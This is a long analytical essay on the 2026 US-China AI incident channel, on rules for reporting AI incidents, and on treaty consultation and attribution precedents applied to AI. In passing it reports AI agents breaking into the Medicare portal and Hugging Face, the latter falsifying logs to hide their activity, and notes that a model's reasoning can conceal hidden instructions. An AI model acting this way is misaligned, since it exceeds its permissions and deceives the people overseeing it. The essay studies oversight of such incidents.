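American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the talks went badly. Four people who were there told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to restrict any capability as a trap. The newspaper names only American officials, so its story may be one-sided, but China's statement after the meeting also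 complained about American restrictions.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the statement was narrower. A president could comply with it and still use nuclear weapons on the advice of an AI system that had misread a radar signal, because a human would have made the decision. The leaders set up no procedure for warning each other about such an error.

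Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue and that it showed little interest. Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Before President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. One official told reporters that the channel's form was "yet to be determined".

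### The September agreement

The channel was still only a proposal four months later, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving out chips kept the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks off the agenda.

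Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, a vice-premier who handles trade. The Chinese report of the meeting, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers trade and mentions AI only in its last sentence. On 24 September a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). It is unclear whether the spokesman meant "first" to disregard Geneva or only to describe the new setting.

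Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have the attention of their presidents, which the diplomats in Geneva may have lacked. But trouble in the trade talks could also disrupt a channel that is part of them. China has cut off contacts over an unrelated dispute before. In August 2022, it cancelled several military dialogues with the United States and suspended talks on climate change after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

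Trump and Xi approved the channel at their summit in Washington, and both governments published statements on 25 and 26 September. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The next meeting was due by November.

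The Chinese wording uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. In the version reported by Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a China-US AI dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next session in November. The two versions probably cover the same systems, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A future official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could still argue that an ordinary agent was not a super intelligence.

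Neither version commits a government to notify the other. Each provides for a channel that governments may choose not to use, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. China's statement was one page long, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The statement also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, so either arrangement might cover an incident with a military AI system. Two days later, Beijing appeared to be presenting the dialogue as a way to advance AI as well as make it safer, judging by the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

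### November 2026

Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

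On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi had called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Its account does not mention the incident channel.

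Bessent later told the American network CNBC that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the American broadcaster VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes it, so for now the only source is Bessent, who took part in them.

The Taiwanese outlet udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November and that preparations were under way in the trade consultation mechanism. Neither government is known to have published an account of the session, so it is uncertain whether it took place and what, if anything, it settled.

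### What remains unpublished

The incidents that would trigger a warning have not been publicly defined. The September statements refer to incidents, Bessent spoke of serious ones, and udn describes a channel for major emergencies. The deadline is equally vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. The article, published on 17 November, adds that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

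Outside experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese government website what OpenAI's did to the Medicare portal, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's, because the harm would be too slight.

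Chan's threshold seems easier for two rivals to accept, because it would produce few alerts and each would be hard to dismiss. But it would delay most warnings until the damage was done. As a compromise, the rivals could report any unauthorised access to a short list of systems, such as hospitals, power grids and military networks, and other incidents only when they cause serious harm. They would then have to tell each other which systems they worry about most, though broad categories would reveal little that an adversary does not already assume.

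Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A channel would probably work mainly for accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it. It might still use the channel to deny an attack or to warn that criminals had stolen a model.

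Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. A Treasury official could forward an alert but could not judge whether an agent's logs showed a harmless search for statistics or the start of something worse. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

### What developers must tell their own governments

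Triolo also said that before the United States and China can agree on a threshold, each needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government might learn of an incident from the victim or from its intelligence services, but the developer usually has the logs and is often the only one who knows that an AI agent was involved. Reporting rules differ widely in what they cover.

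| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55, and the 2025 code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the voluntary code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
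| California: SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
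| China: cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to the cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, to the sector's regulator and the police | Incidents above set levels, such as a leak of more than a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

Few of these rules would have required anyone to report the Medicare intrusion. California's law probably did not apply, because the intrusion injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, and getting round a block on a website is not deceiving the developer. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to deception, because the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If California's law had covered the Medicare intrusion, its 15-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have expired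 by 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Australia.

The European code, which gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, fits such cases better. But the AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in internal tests. A company could argue that it did not have to report anything to the AI Office until it released the model. The code also binds only the companies that signed it, and Meta refused to sign.

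China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest, and its central government can learn of a major incident within hours. However, the measures are written for operators whose own networks suffer the damage. If a Chinese developer's agent entered a hospital's network in Ohio, the developer's systems would be working normally, and the company might not have to tell anyone. The Chinese authorities would probably hear quickly about an American agent in a Chinese network, but they might never hear about a Chinese agent in an American one, which is the information they would need for a channel in which each side warns the other about its own models.

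In the United States, AI developers report to the states, but the federal government controls the channel to Beijing. No federal law places a comparable general duty on developers. California's emergency office may forward a report to Washington but does not have to. A warning about a Californian company's agent would therefore go from the company to Sacramento, then to Washington, then to Beijing, and the law requires only the first step. Congress could remove one step by having developers report to a federal agency.

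A reporting duty also depends on the developer noticing what its system has done. Even a one-hour deadline helps little if it starts at discovery and the discovery comes weeks late. Gilad Abiri points out in the Caixin article that notification works only after something has gone wrong. He proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would still come too late for the 2026 incidents unless they also covered the tests that developers run before release.

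## Consultation: asking for an explanation before making a finding

If a warning does not explain why an incident happened, a state can ask for an explanation without claiming that anyone has broken a rule. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 covers consultation and complaints in separate articles. Under Article V, members consult each other about any problem with the treaty. Under Article VI, a member that "finds" another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council.

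### Two treaty procedures

The BWC bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiations to add an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, so members with suspicions have little to rely on except consultation under Article V. The article gives no procedure, so later conferences of the members supplied one. Any member may ask for a consultative meeting open to all the others. Under the Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992), the request goes to the treaty's depositaries, the British, American and Russian governments. They must hold an informal meeting within 30 days of the request to make the arrangements, and the formal meeting within 60 days.

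The accused state has no such deadline. Members have agreed only to give a "specific, timely response" to an allegation. If the response does not satisfy the state that asked, the meeting may suggest ways to clarify the matter, with the help of technical experts, or start another UN procedure. Any member may also take a complaint to the Security Council. In practice the meetings have worked by consensus, so an accused state can prevent any conclusion against it.

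The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stricter about time. Under *Article IX*, a member with a doubt about another state may write to it directly, and that state must reply within 10 days and explain how its information resolves the doubt. The asking state may also go through the Executive Council, the convention's smaller governing body, which forwards the question within 24 hours. The other state again has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the asking state can demand a fuller one, and the Council may have experts examine the available information and report on the facts. The asking state may then request a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or is urgent, it may seek a special session of all the members, which a third of them must support. Either session may recommend measures.

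A member does not have to complete these steps before it demands a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to any site in the accused state. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours, and the two states involved cannot vote. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that the inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

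In October 2021, 45 members used the 10-day rule to ask Russia to explain the 2020 nerve-agent poisoning of Alexei Navalny, an opposition politician. The rule obliged Russia to reply, and it did so within days, but the reply was not useful because it consisted mostly of questions for Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

### Commissions that meet regularly

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent body for such questions in 1972, the year they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Their Standing Consultative Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Because the commission met regularly, either side could ask about a suspicious activity without calling a special meeting that the rest of the world would see as an accusation.

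The method worked well for small problems. The Soviet Union objected to shelters that hid American missile silos from its satellites, and the United States eventually made them smaller. The United States objected that Soviet tests of an air-defence radar might have been tests of a missile defence, and the tests soon stopped. Neither government had to admit a violation or give up much.

A larger problem arose in 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Soviet officials told the commission that this one would track spacecraft, and they kept to that explanation for years. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in October 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. By then the Soviet leadership wanted better relations with the West,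 which probably explains the admission better than the talks in Geneva do.

The most recent of these bodies, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, served the New START treaty of 2010 on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States wanted to discuss resuming inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, at a session in Cairo in November 2022. Russia called off the session the day before. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in non-compliance, partly for refusing to meet. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

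### Cuba's complaint against the United States

In October 1996 an American government plane crossed Cuba on its way to Colombia, and a few weeks later Cuban farmers found their crops infested with *Thrips palmi*, an insect new to the island. Cuba suspected a biological attack and first asked Washington for an explanation. According to Cuba's official account, reprinted in The Militant, an American socialist newspaper, the United States replied on 12 February 1997 that the pilot had released only smoke, to make himself visible to a Cuban airliner below. Unsatisfied, Cuba asked Russia, a depositary of the convention, to arrange a consultative meeting. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the United States called the charge ridiculous but agreed to attend, saying it wanted to show support for the convention.

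British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired the meeting, which took place in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997. The official record, *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), lists 81 participating members, although the Arms Control Association's *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* gives 75. Each side had 30 minutes to present its case. In a broadcast transcript kept by the Federation of American Scientists, Soutar said that the flight and the infestation had both clearly happened, but that the meeting could not establish that one had caused the other.

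Some members thought questions remained open, while others thought that holding the meeting was enough to fulfil the duty to consult. They compromised by inviting written observations by 27 September and asking Soutar to report by the end of the year. Thirteen states sent observations, according to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Several found the charge unsupported. The Miami Herald reported that China and Vietnam said they could not draw definite conclusions. Soutar's final report also reached no definitive conclusion, citing technical complexity and the passage of time among other reasons.

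UNIDIR regards the case as a procedural success, and in a limited sense it was. Cuba got a hearing and an answer, and it did not pursue the matter in the Security Council, where the United States could have vetoed any resolution. But the members met ten months after the flight, when little fresh evidence remained, and Cuba did not ask for the outside experts it was entitled to.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

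Russia made the second request on 29 June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of doing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The Russian Foreign Ministry's working paper, *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022), began with a 2005 agreement between the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry, under which the United States financed projects in Ukraine. Ukraine and the United States said their cooperation was peaceful.

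The depositaries narrowly kept to the timetable. The informal meeting took place on 27 July, and the formal one opened on 26 August, 58 days after the request, before adjourning until 5 September. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), 89 members took part, and the meeting was held in private without summary records. Russia presented its questions on 5 September, Ukraine and the United States answered over two days, and 42 members made statements on 7 September. The meeting ended two days later without consensus on an outcome. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* counts only eight states that gave Russia even limited support and more than five times as many that rejected its allegations. This time the members did not agree on any written follow-up.

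In October Russia took the matter to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had used before. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Russia's draft resolution would have created a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. The minutes of the 2 November vote (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, 2022) record two votes in favour (China and Russia), three against (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) and abstentions by all ten elected members. The draft fell seven votes short, so it failed without a veto (Security Council Report, *Ukraine*, 2022).

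The elected members had different reasons for abstaining. Mexico accepted that the Council could take up an Article VI complaint, but said that Russia had not produced credible evidence and should not sit on a commission investigating a country it was at war with. Ghana wanted a convincing initial case and pointed to the lack of consensus in Geneva. The United Arab Emirates was reluctant to set a precedent for Article VI without broad agreement in the Council.

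The permanent members disagreed about what the consultation had achieved. The American ambassador said that her government and Ukraine had answered the allegations point by point and "debunked every single one". China's representative said that Russia's questions "were not fully answered" and that an investigation was reasonable. Most states at the meeting sided with the United States, and Russia's evidence seems to have been weak. Still, a government that had not attended could not check the claims against minutes or an expert report. A short factual report by independent experts, like the one the chemical convention provides for, would have made it harder for Russia to say that nobody had answered its questions.

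### The Six-Party Talks

China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas began meeting in Beijing in August 2003 to discuss North Korea's nuclear programme. The IAEA had already found North Korea in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, so these talks were not consultation in the strict sense. But China wanted to see what negotiation could correct before anyone imposed penalties.

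At first the talks seemed to succeed. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes in return for energy aid and security assurances. In the same month, the US Treasury acted against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea stayed away from the talks for more than a year and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

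The talks resumed, and in July 2007 North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon, where it made plutonium. A year later it handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities. The negotiators then failed to agree on how inspectors would verify the declaration, and North Korea left the talks in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned one of its rocket launches. It carried out a second nuclear test in May. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a plant for enriching uranium, which is a second route to a bomb. It must have been preparing the plant for some time.

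American critics had warned that North Korea would use the talks to gain time, and the enrichment plant is evidence that they were right. But the reactor stayed off until 2013, which limited the plutonium available for weapons. The agreement worked best where outsiders could check compliance. Inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm that the reactor was off, but nobody was inspecting the places where North Korea might have been enriching uranium.

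### The dispute over consulting first

China and Russia usually argue that states should talk to each other before making accusations. A government can correct a mistake more easily if it does not have to admit to one, and a public accusation gives its officials a reason to stop cooperating. The accusation may also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have, while China, France and Russia wanted to give the inspectors more time.

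Governments that distrust consultation reply that a violator can use the time to finish or hide its work. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. It was 1992 before President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. The Soviet Union had meanwhile kept a large biological weapons programme going.

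Governments have changed their positions when their own conduct was in question. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain gave Russia about a day and a half to explain. Russia replied that the chemical convention allowed it 10 days and called for a joint investigation. In 2022 Russia was the accuser, and it wanted the Council to investigate within weeks of a consultation that had gone badly for it. The United States, now among the accused, said the consultation had settled the matter, and Britain agreed. China supported an investigation of the American-funded laboratories, but the year before it had rejected a WHO plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan as part of a second study of the origins of Covid-19. It treated the question of a laboratory leak as already dealt with by the first study, which Chinese and foreign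 scientists had carried out together.

This inconsistency makes the governments less credible, but both arguments can be right in different cases. The risk of consulting first depends mainly on what the accused state can do during the talks. In August 1997, another month of discussion could have done little further harm in Cuba. But after an AI incident, the agent may still be running, and the company's computers may automatically delete the records of what it did. A short deadline and an immediate duty to preserve those records would remove much of the danger without requiring a finding first.

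States might also use consultation for propaganda. Think Global Health, an American website on health policy, warned that Russia's 2022 request could taint the BWC procedure. Under the chemical convention, members must refrain from unfounded inspection requests, and the Executive Council may consider making an abusive accuser bear some of the cost. An AI agreement could include the same rules, although the charge probably wouldn't deter a wealthy state that wanted publicity.

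### What a developer's home state would have to disclose

No treaty gives a state a right to consultation after an AI incident, and nothing published about the US-China AI dialogue shows that either government must answer the other's questions. Norland, the invented state whose port an AI agent shut down, could ask P, the developer's home state, for an explanation, but P would be free not to reply. If the two had an agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, P would have to answer within 10 days.

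Norland could not wait 10 days for some of the answers. Within hours it would need to know whether the agent had stopped, whether other copies of it were running, and which of the port's passwords it had obtained. P would also have to order the company to keep all its records of the incident. The 10 days would then be for explaining what had happened.

That explanation would have to include the agent's instructions and permissions, and the identity of the person or organisation that gave it the task. Without these, Norland could not tell an accident from an attack. P would also have to provide a log of the commands the agent ran on the port's computers and a list of the data it copied. Norland could check the log's times and commands against the port's own records. P might still leave out steps that the port's computers never recorded, but it would be difficult to invent a false account that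 fitted the recorded steps. P would also have to say when the company and the government each learned of the intrusion, what they had changed since, and how they had tested the change.

P would not have to hand over the model itself, but the logs might reveal unknown security flaws or private information about the company's other customers. The chemical convention lets an inspected state protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty, and P could similarly let a few of Norland's engineers read the logs in the company's offices. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked this way at OpenAI, but OpenAI chose them and limited the dates they examined. Norland should have a say in who reads the logs and which dates they examine.

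If P's law does not let officials demand a private company's records, P could miss the disclosure deadline even if it wanted to cooperate. The agreement would therefore have to require each member to pass a law granting this power in advance, much as the BWC requires its members to take national measures against banned activities within their territory.

Norland would have to disclose information too. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty, but withheld details that might have exposed its intelligence sources. Russia complained for years that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. P could make a similar complaint if Norland refused to share the port's records. Those records might show that the port had ignored a known security flaw for months, which Norland's government would be reluctant to admit to its own voters, let alone to P.

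## Attribution: establishing what happened and who is responsible

A state that does not believe the explanation it gets in consultation has to establish the facts another way. Attribution involves three questions: what happened, who did it, and whether it broke a rule. Answering one does not settle the others. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, to analyse the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who had made or used it. Britain relied on its own intelligence when it blamed Russia.

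### Chemical attacks in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate was only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, and Russia blamed the rebels. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up the stockpile it declared.

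Reports of attacks continued, now mostly involving chlorine, which Syria could lawfully keep for uses such as treating water. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014, again without authority to name a culprit. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism to fill this gap. The UN and the OPCW ran it together, and its task was to identify those responsible wherever the mission had found that an attack had probably taken place. By October 2016 its investigators had attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and one mustard gas attack to Islamic State. Russia thought the evidence against Syria was weak but let the Council renew the mandate for another year.

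On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia first said that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of chemicals, and later that a bomb had gone off on the ground, which would have suggested that the Syrian air force was not responsible. The investigators considered the town too dangerous to visit, so they relied on witnesses, videos, satellite images and samples that other people had collected. Their best evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched an ingredient from Syria's own stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled before the stockpile was destroyed. On 26 October the investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. But they also reported that hospital records listed dozens of patients as admitted before the attack, and they had not established whether this was due to careless record-keeping or a staged event.

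By then Russia had begun to shut down the investigation. On 24 October, two days before the report came out, it vetoed an American draft that would have renewed the mandate for a year, saying that the Council should read the report first. It vetoed a second American draft on 16 November and, the next day, a Japanese draft that would have given the investigators 30 more days while the Council went on negotiating. China abstained each time. A competing Russian text, which would have made the investigators set aside their findings on Khan Shaykhun and start again, won only four votes, and the mandate then ran out.

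Some of Russia's criticism was reasonable. Investigators who cannot visit a site depend on whoever collected the samples, and in Khan Shaykhun those people lived under rebel control. But Russia could have accepted Japan's proposed 30-day extension and used the time to negotiate better methods, rather than ending the investigation with its veto.

The next dispute was over whether an attack had happened. On 7 April 2018 more than 40 people died in Douma, near Damascus. Russia said that rescue workers had staged the scene, and three days later it vetoed an American draft resolution to create a new investigative body. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 14 April, but Syria and Russia cited security problems, and the inspectors did not see the site until 21 April.

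Britain then took the matter to the conference of all the convention's members, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, well over the required two-thirds, to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, China and India voted against. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the majority was rewriting the convention without following the amendment procedure. China objected that the staff's work was technical and that forcing a vote would split an organisation used to deciding by consensus. The majority replied that the convention already empowers the conference to review compliance and act on it. The text supports the majority, since it does not reserve attribution for the Council. China's concern was more practical than legal and proved partly right, as votes on Syria have divided the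 members ever since.

By early 2024 the OPCW's new team had attributed five attacks to Syrian government forces, including the one in Douma, and one to Islamic State. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. The Syrian government of the time refused to deal with the team, and its protector, Russia, rejected the findings. Most member states could therefore get an official finding of responsibility but could not make Russia accept it. The attributions required a treaty that clearly banned the conduct, an organisation with its own laboratories, and samples from the suspect's stockpile. No AI agreement provides any of these.

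### Public accusations over cyber operations

Cyber operations have no equivalent of the OPCW, so governments make accusations themselves, often in groups. In July 2021 the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and several other governments issued statements about the hacking of Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. Washington and London blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The EU said only that the activity came from Chinese territory, which left open whether the Chinese government was behind it. China called the accusations groundless and said the evidence was incomplete.

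American and British legal advisers hold that no rule requires a government to publish its evidence. Publication might show a hacker how to avoid detection next time, or expose a source. China and Russia reply by citing the 2015 report of the UN expert group, which American and British experts also agreed to. The report says that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but it does not specify what would count as substantiation or who would need to see the evidence. An accuser could meet a reasonable version of this demand by showing its evidence in confidence to a few states outside the dispute, but it would have to trust them with its secrets.

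China and Russia make such accusations too. In 2023 Russia's Federal Security Service accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of infecting thousands of iPhones in Russia. In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three alleged NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computers of the Asian Winter Games. Their position is therefore hard to see as a principled rejection of public attribution by the two governments.

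The UN working group open to all member states finished in July 2025 with a report that every government accepted. The report kept the existing voluntary norms. Under one of these norms, states should consider all relevant information, including the difficulty of attribution, before they respond to an incident. The report did not set a standard of evidence or create a body to investigate incidents, and Russia did not get the binding treaty it wanted.

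The main result was a permanent successor, usually called the Global Mechanism. Under the 2025 report, it was to be organised by March 2026 and then hold a plenary meeting every year, with two smaller groups for practical work. It decides by consensus and has no power to examine an incident. Nothing published by late November 2026 suggests that it had made progress on the disagreement about evidence.

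### The attack on French refrigerators

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 shops and other sites in France. Food spoiled, and at least 15 fires started. On 9 November, five French cyber, military and intelligence agencies blamed Iran in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). They believed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had ordered the attack and that Shahid Kaveh, one of the Guards' cyber units, had carried it out.

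French officials had linked the attack to computers that the unit used, matched the method to its earlier operations and found traces of Farsi, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. Prosecutors added that internet addresses used in the attack led to devices in Iran, The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reported. A careful impostor could plant Farsi or route an attack through Iran, so the match with earlier operations matters more. However, outsiders cannot check that match without the underlying data. Reuters could not establish exactly how the French had reached their conclusion, but it learned from three people that Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attack at least two weeks before the French announcement. This would strengthen the case if Microsoft used its own evidence.

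Iran called the accusation "baseless and malicious", according to Xinhua's *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack* (2026). France summoned the Iranian ambassador, promised to seek EU sanctions, and opened a judicial investigation. Prosecutors in that investigation are seeking international arrest warrants. A trial would let a court test the evidence, though Iran is unlikely to hand over its officers.

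### Bessent's claims about Chinese models

Three days after the French announcement, Bessent, the US treasury secretary, added an accusation that France had not made. At the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, he said of the refrigerator attack, "That was a Chinese model." He described it as Iranians using Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He put the number of affected shops at 150, far below the French figure.

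On 20 November Bessent went much further in an interview on CNBC's *Squawk on the Street* (Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). After describing the spread of foreign models, most of them Chinese, he said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He used "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI. Frudd (2026) quotes the remark at length but reports no evidence for it, and none has appeared since.

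Taken literally, the claim is false, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were OpenAI's, and Anthropic has admitted to breaches by its own models. Bessent may have meant only deliberate attacks by hostile people, but a well-known case contradicts that too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, an American model, against about 30 organisations.

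The claim about the refrigerators could still be true. Anyone can download many Chinese models and remove their safeguards, and Iranian hackers would have little reason to rely on an American company that could cut them off. These are reasons to suspect that a Chinese model was involved, but Bessent stated it as a fact.

China's replies came mainly from state newspapers. A day after the Heritage speech, *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quoted a Chinese professor, Hu Qimu, who pointed out that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. Nobody raised the matter at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing that day, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026* (2026).

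The fullest reply appeared on 27 November in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. It called the accusation a fabrication and said that no document from the French, American, German or Swedish cyber agencies mentioned a Chinese model. It also cited a British official's view that the hackers had exploited known flaws in old equipment and did not need advanced AI, though they could still have used it. The newspaper also praised two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Tencent, for removing material on hacking from the training data of their latest models. This point is weaker, because both models came out after the attack of 11 October and the hackers could not have used them. The article answers only the claim about the refrigerators, and there is no known official Chinese reply to the CNBC remark.

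Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If he had evidence about a Chinese model, the incident channel was an obvious place to send it, and China could then have asked the developer to look for matching activity. There is no public sign that he sent any. An official who makes accusations on television without evidence will find it harder to get a serious answer when he later has evidence.

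### Which model, and who was running it

Even good evidence that a Chinese model was involved would not have shown that China was responsible for the refrigerators. Several other parties may stand between an AI system and a government: the company that trained the model, the company whose computers run it, and the person who gave it the task. In the French case, the person who gave the task mattered most, and France says he worked for Iran.

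Investigators have the best chance of identifying a model when its developer also runs it, because each request passes through the developer's computers and the developer can match its records to the time of the attack. If attackers download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer has no such records. The victim may find code that resembles a certain model's work, but this is weak evidence. Developers train models on other models' output, so different models may write similar code, and attackers can rewrite the code before using it. Even identifying the model would narrow the suspects less than tracing a sarin sample to a stockpile, because few states have such stockpiles, while thousands of people may have the same model file.

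Intent is even harder to establish. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon partly by its purpose, which is why chlorine is lawful in a waterworks but not in a bomb. Most laws against hacking likewise depend on what a person knew or intended. When an agent enters a network without being told to, there may be no person who knew about the intrusion or intended it. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which is useful evidence, but researchers have found that this reasoning can omit what influenced the model. An agent that wrote that it was looking for a statistic may still have been following a hidden instruction, so investigators also need to see all the input it received.

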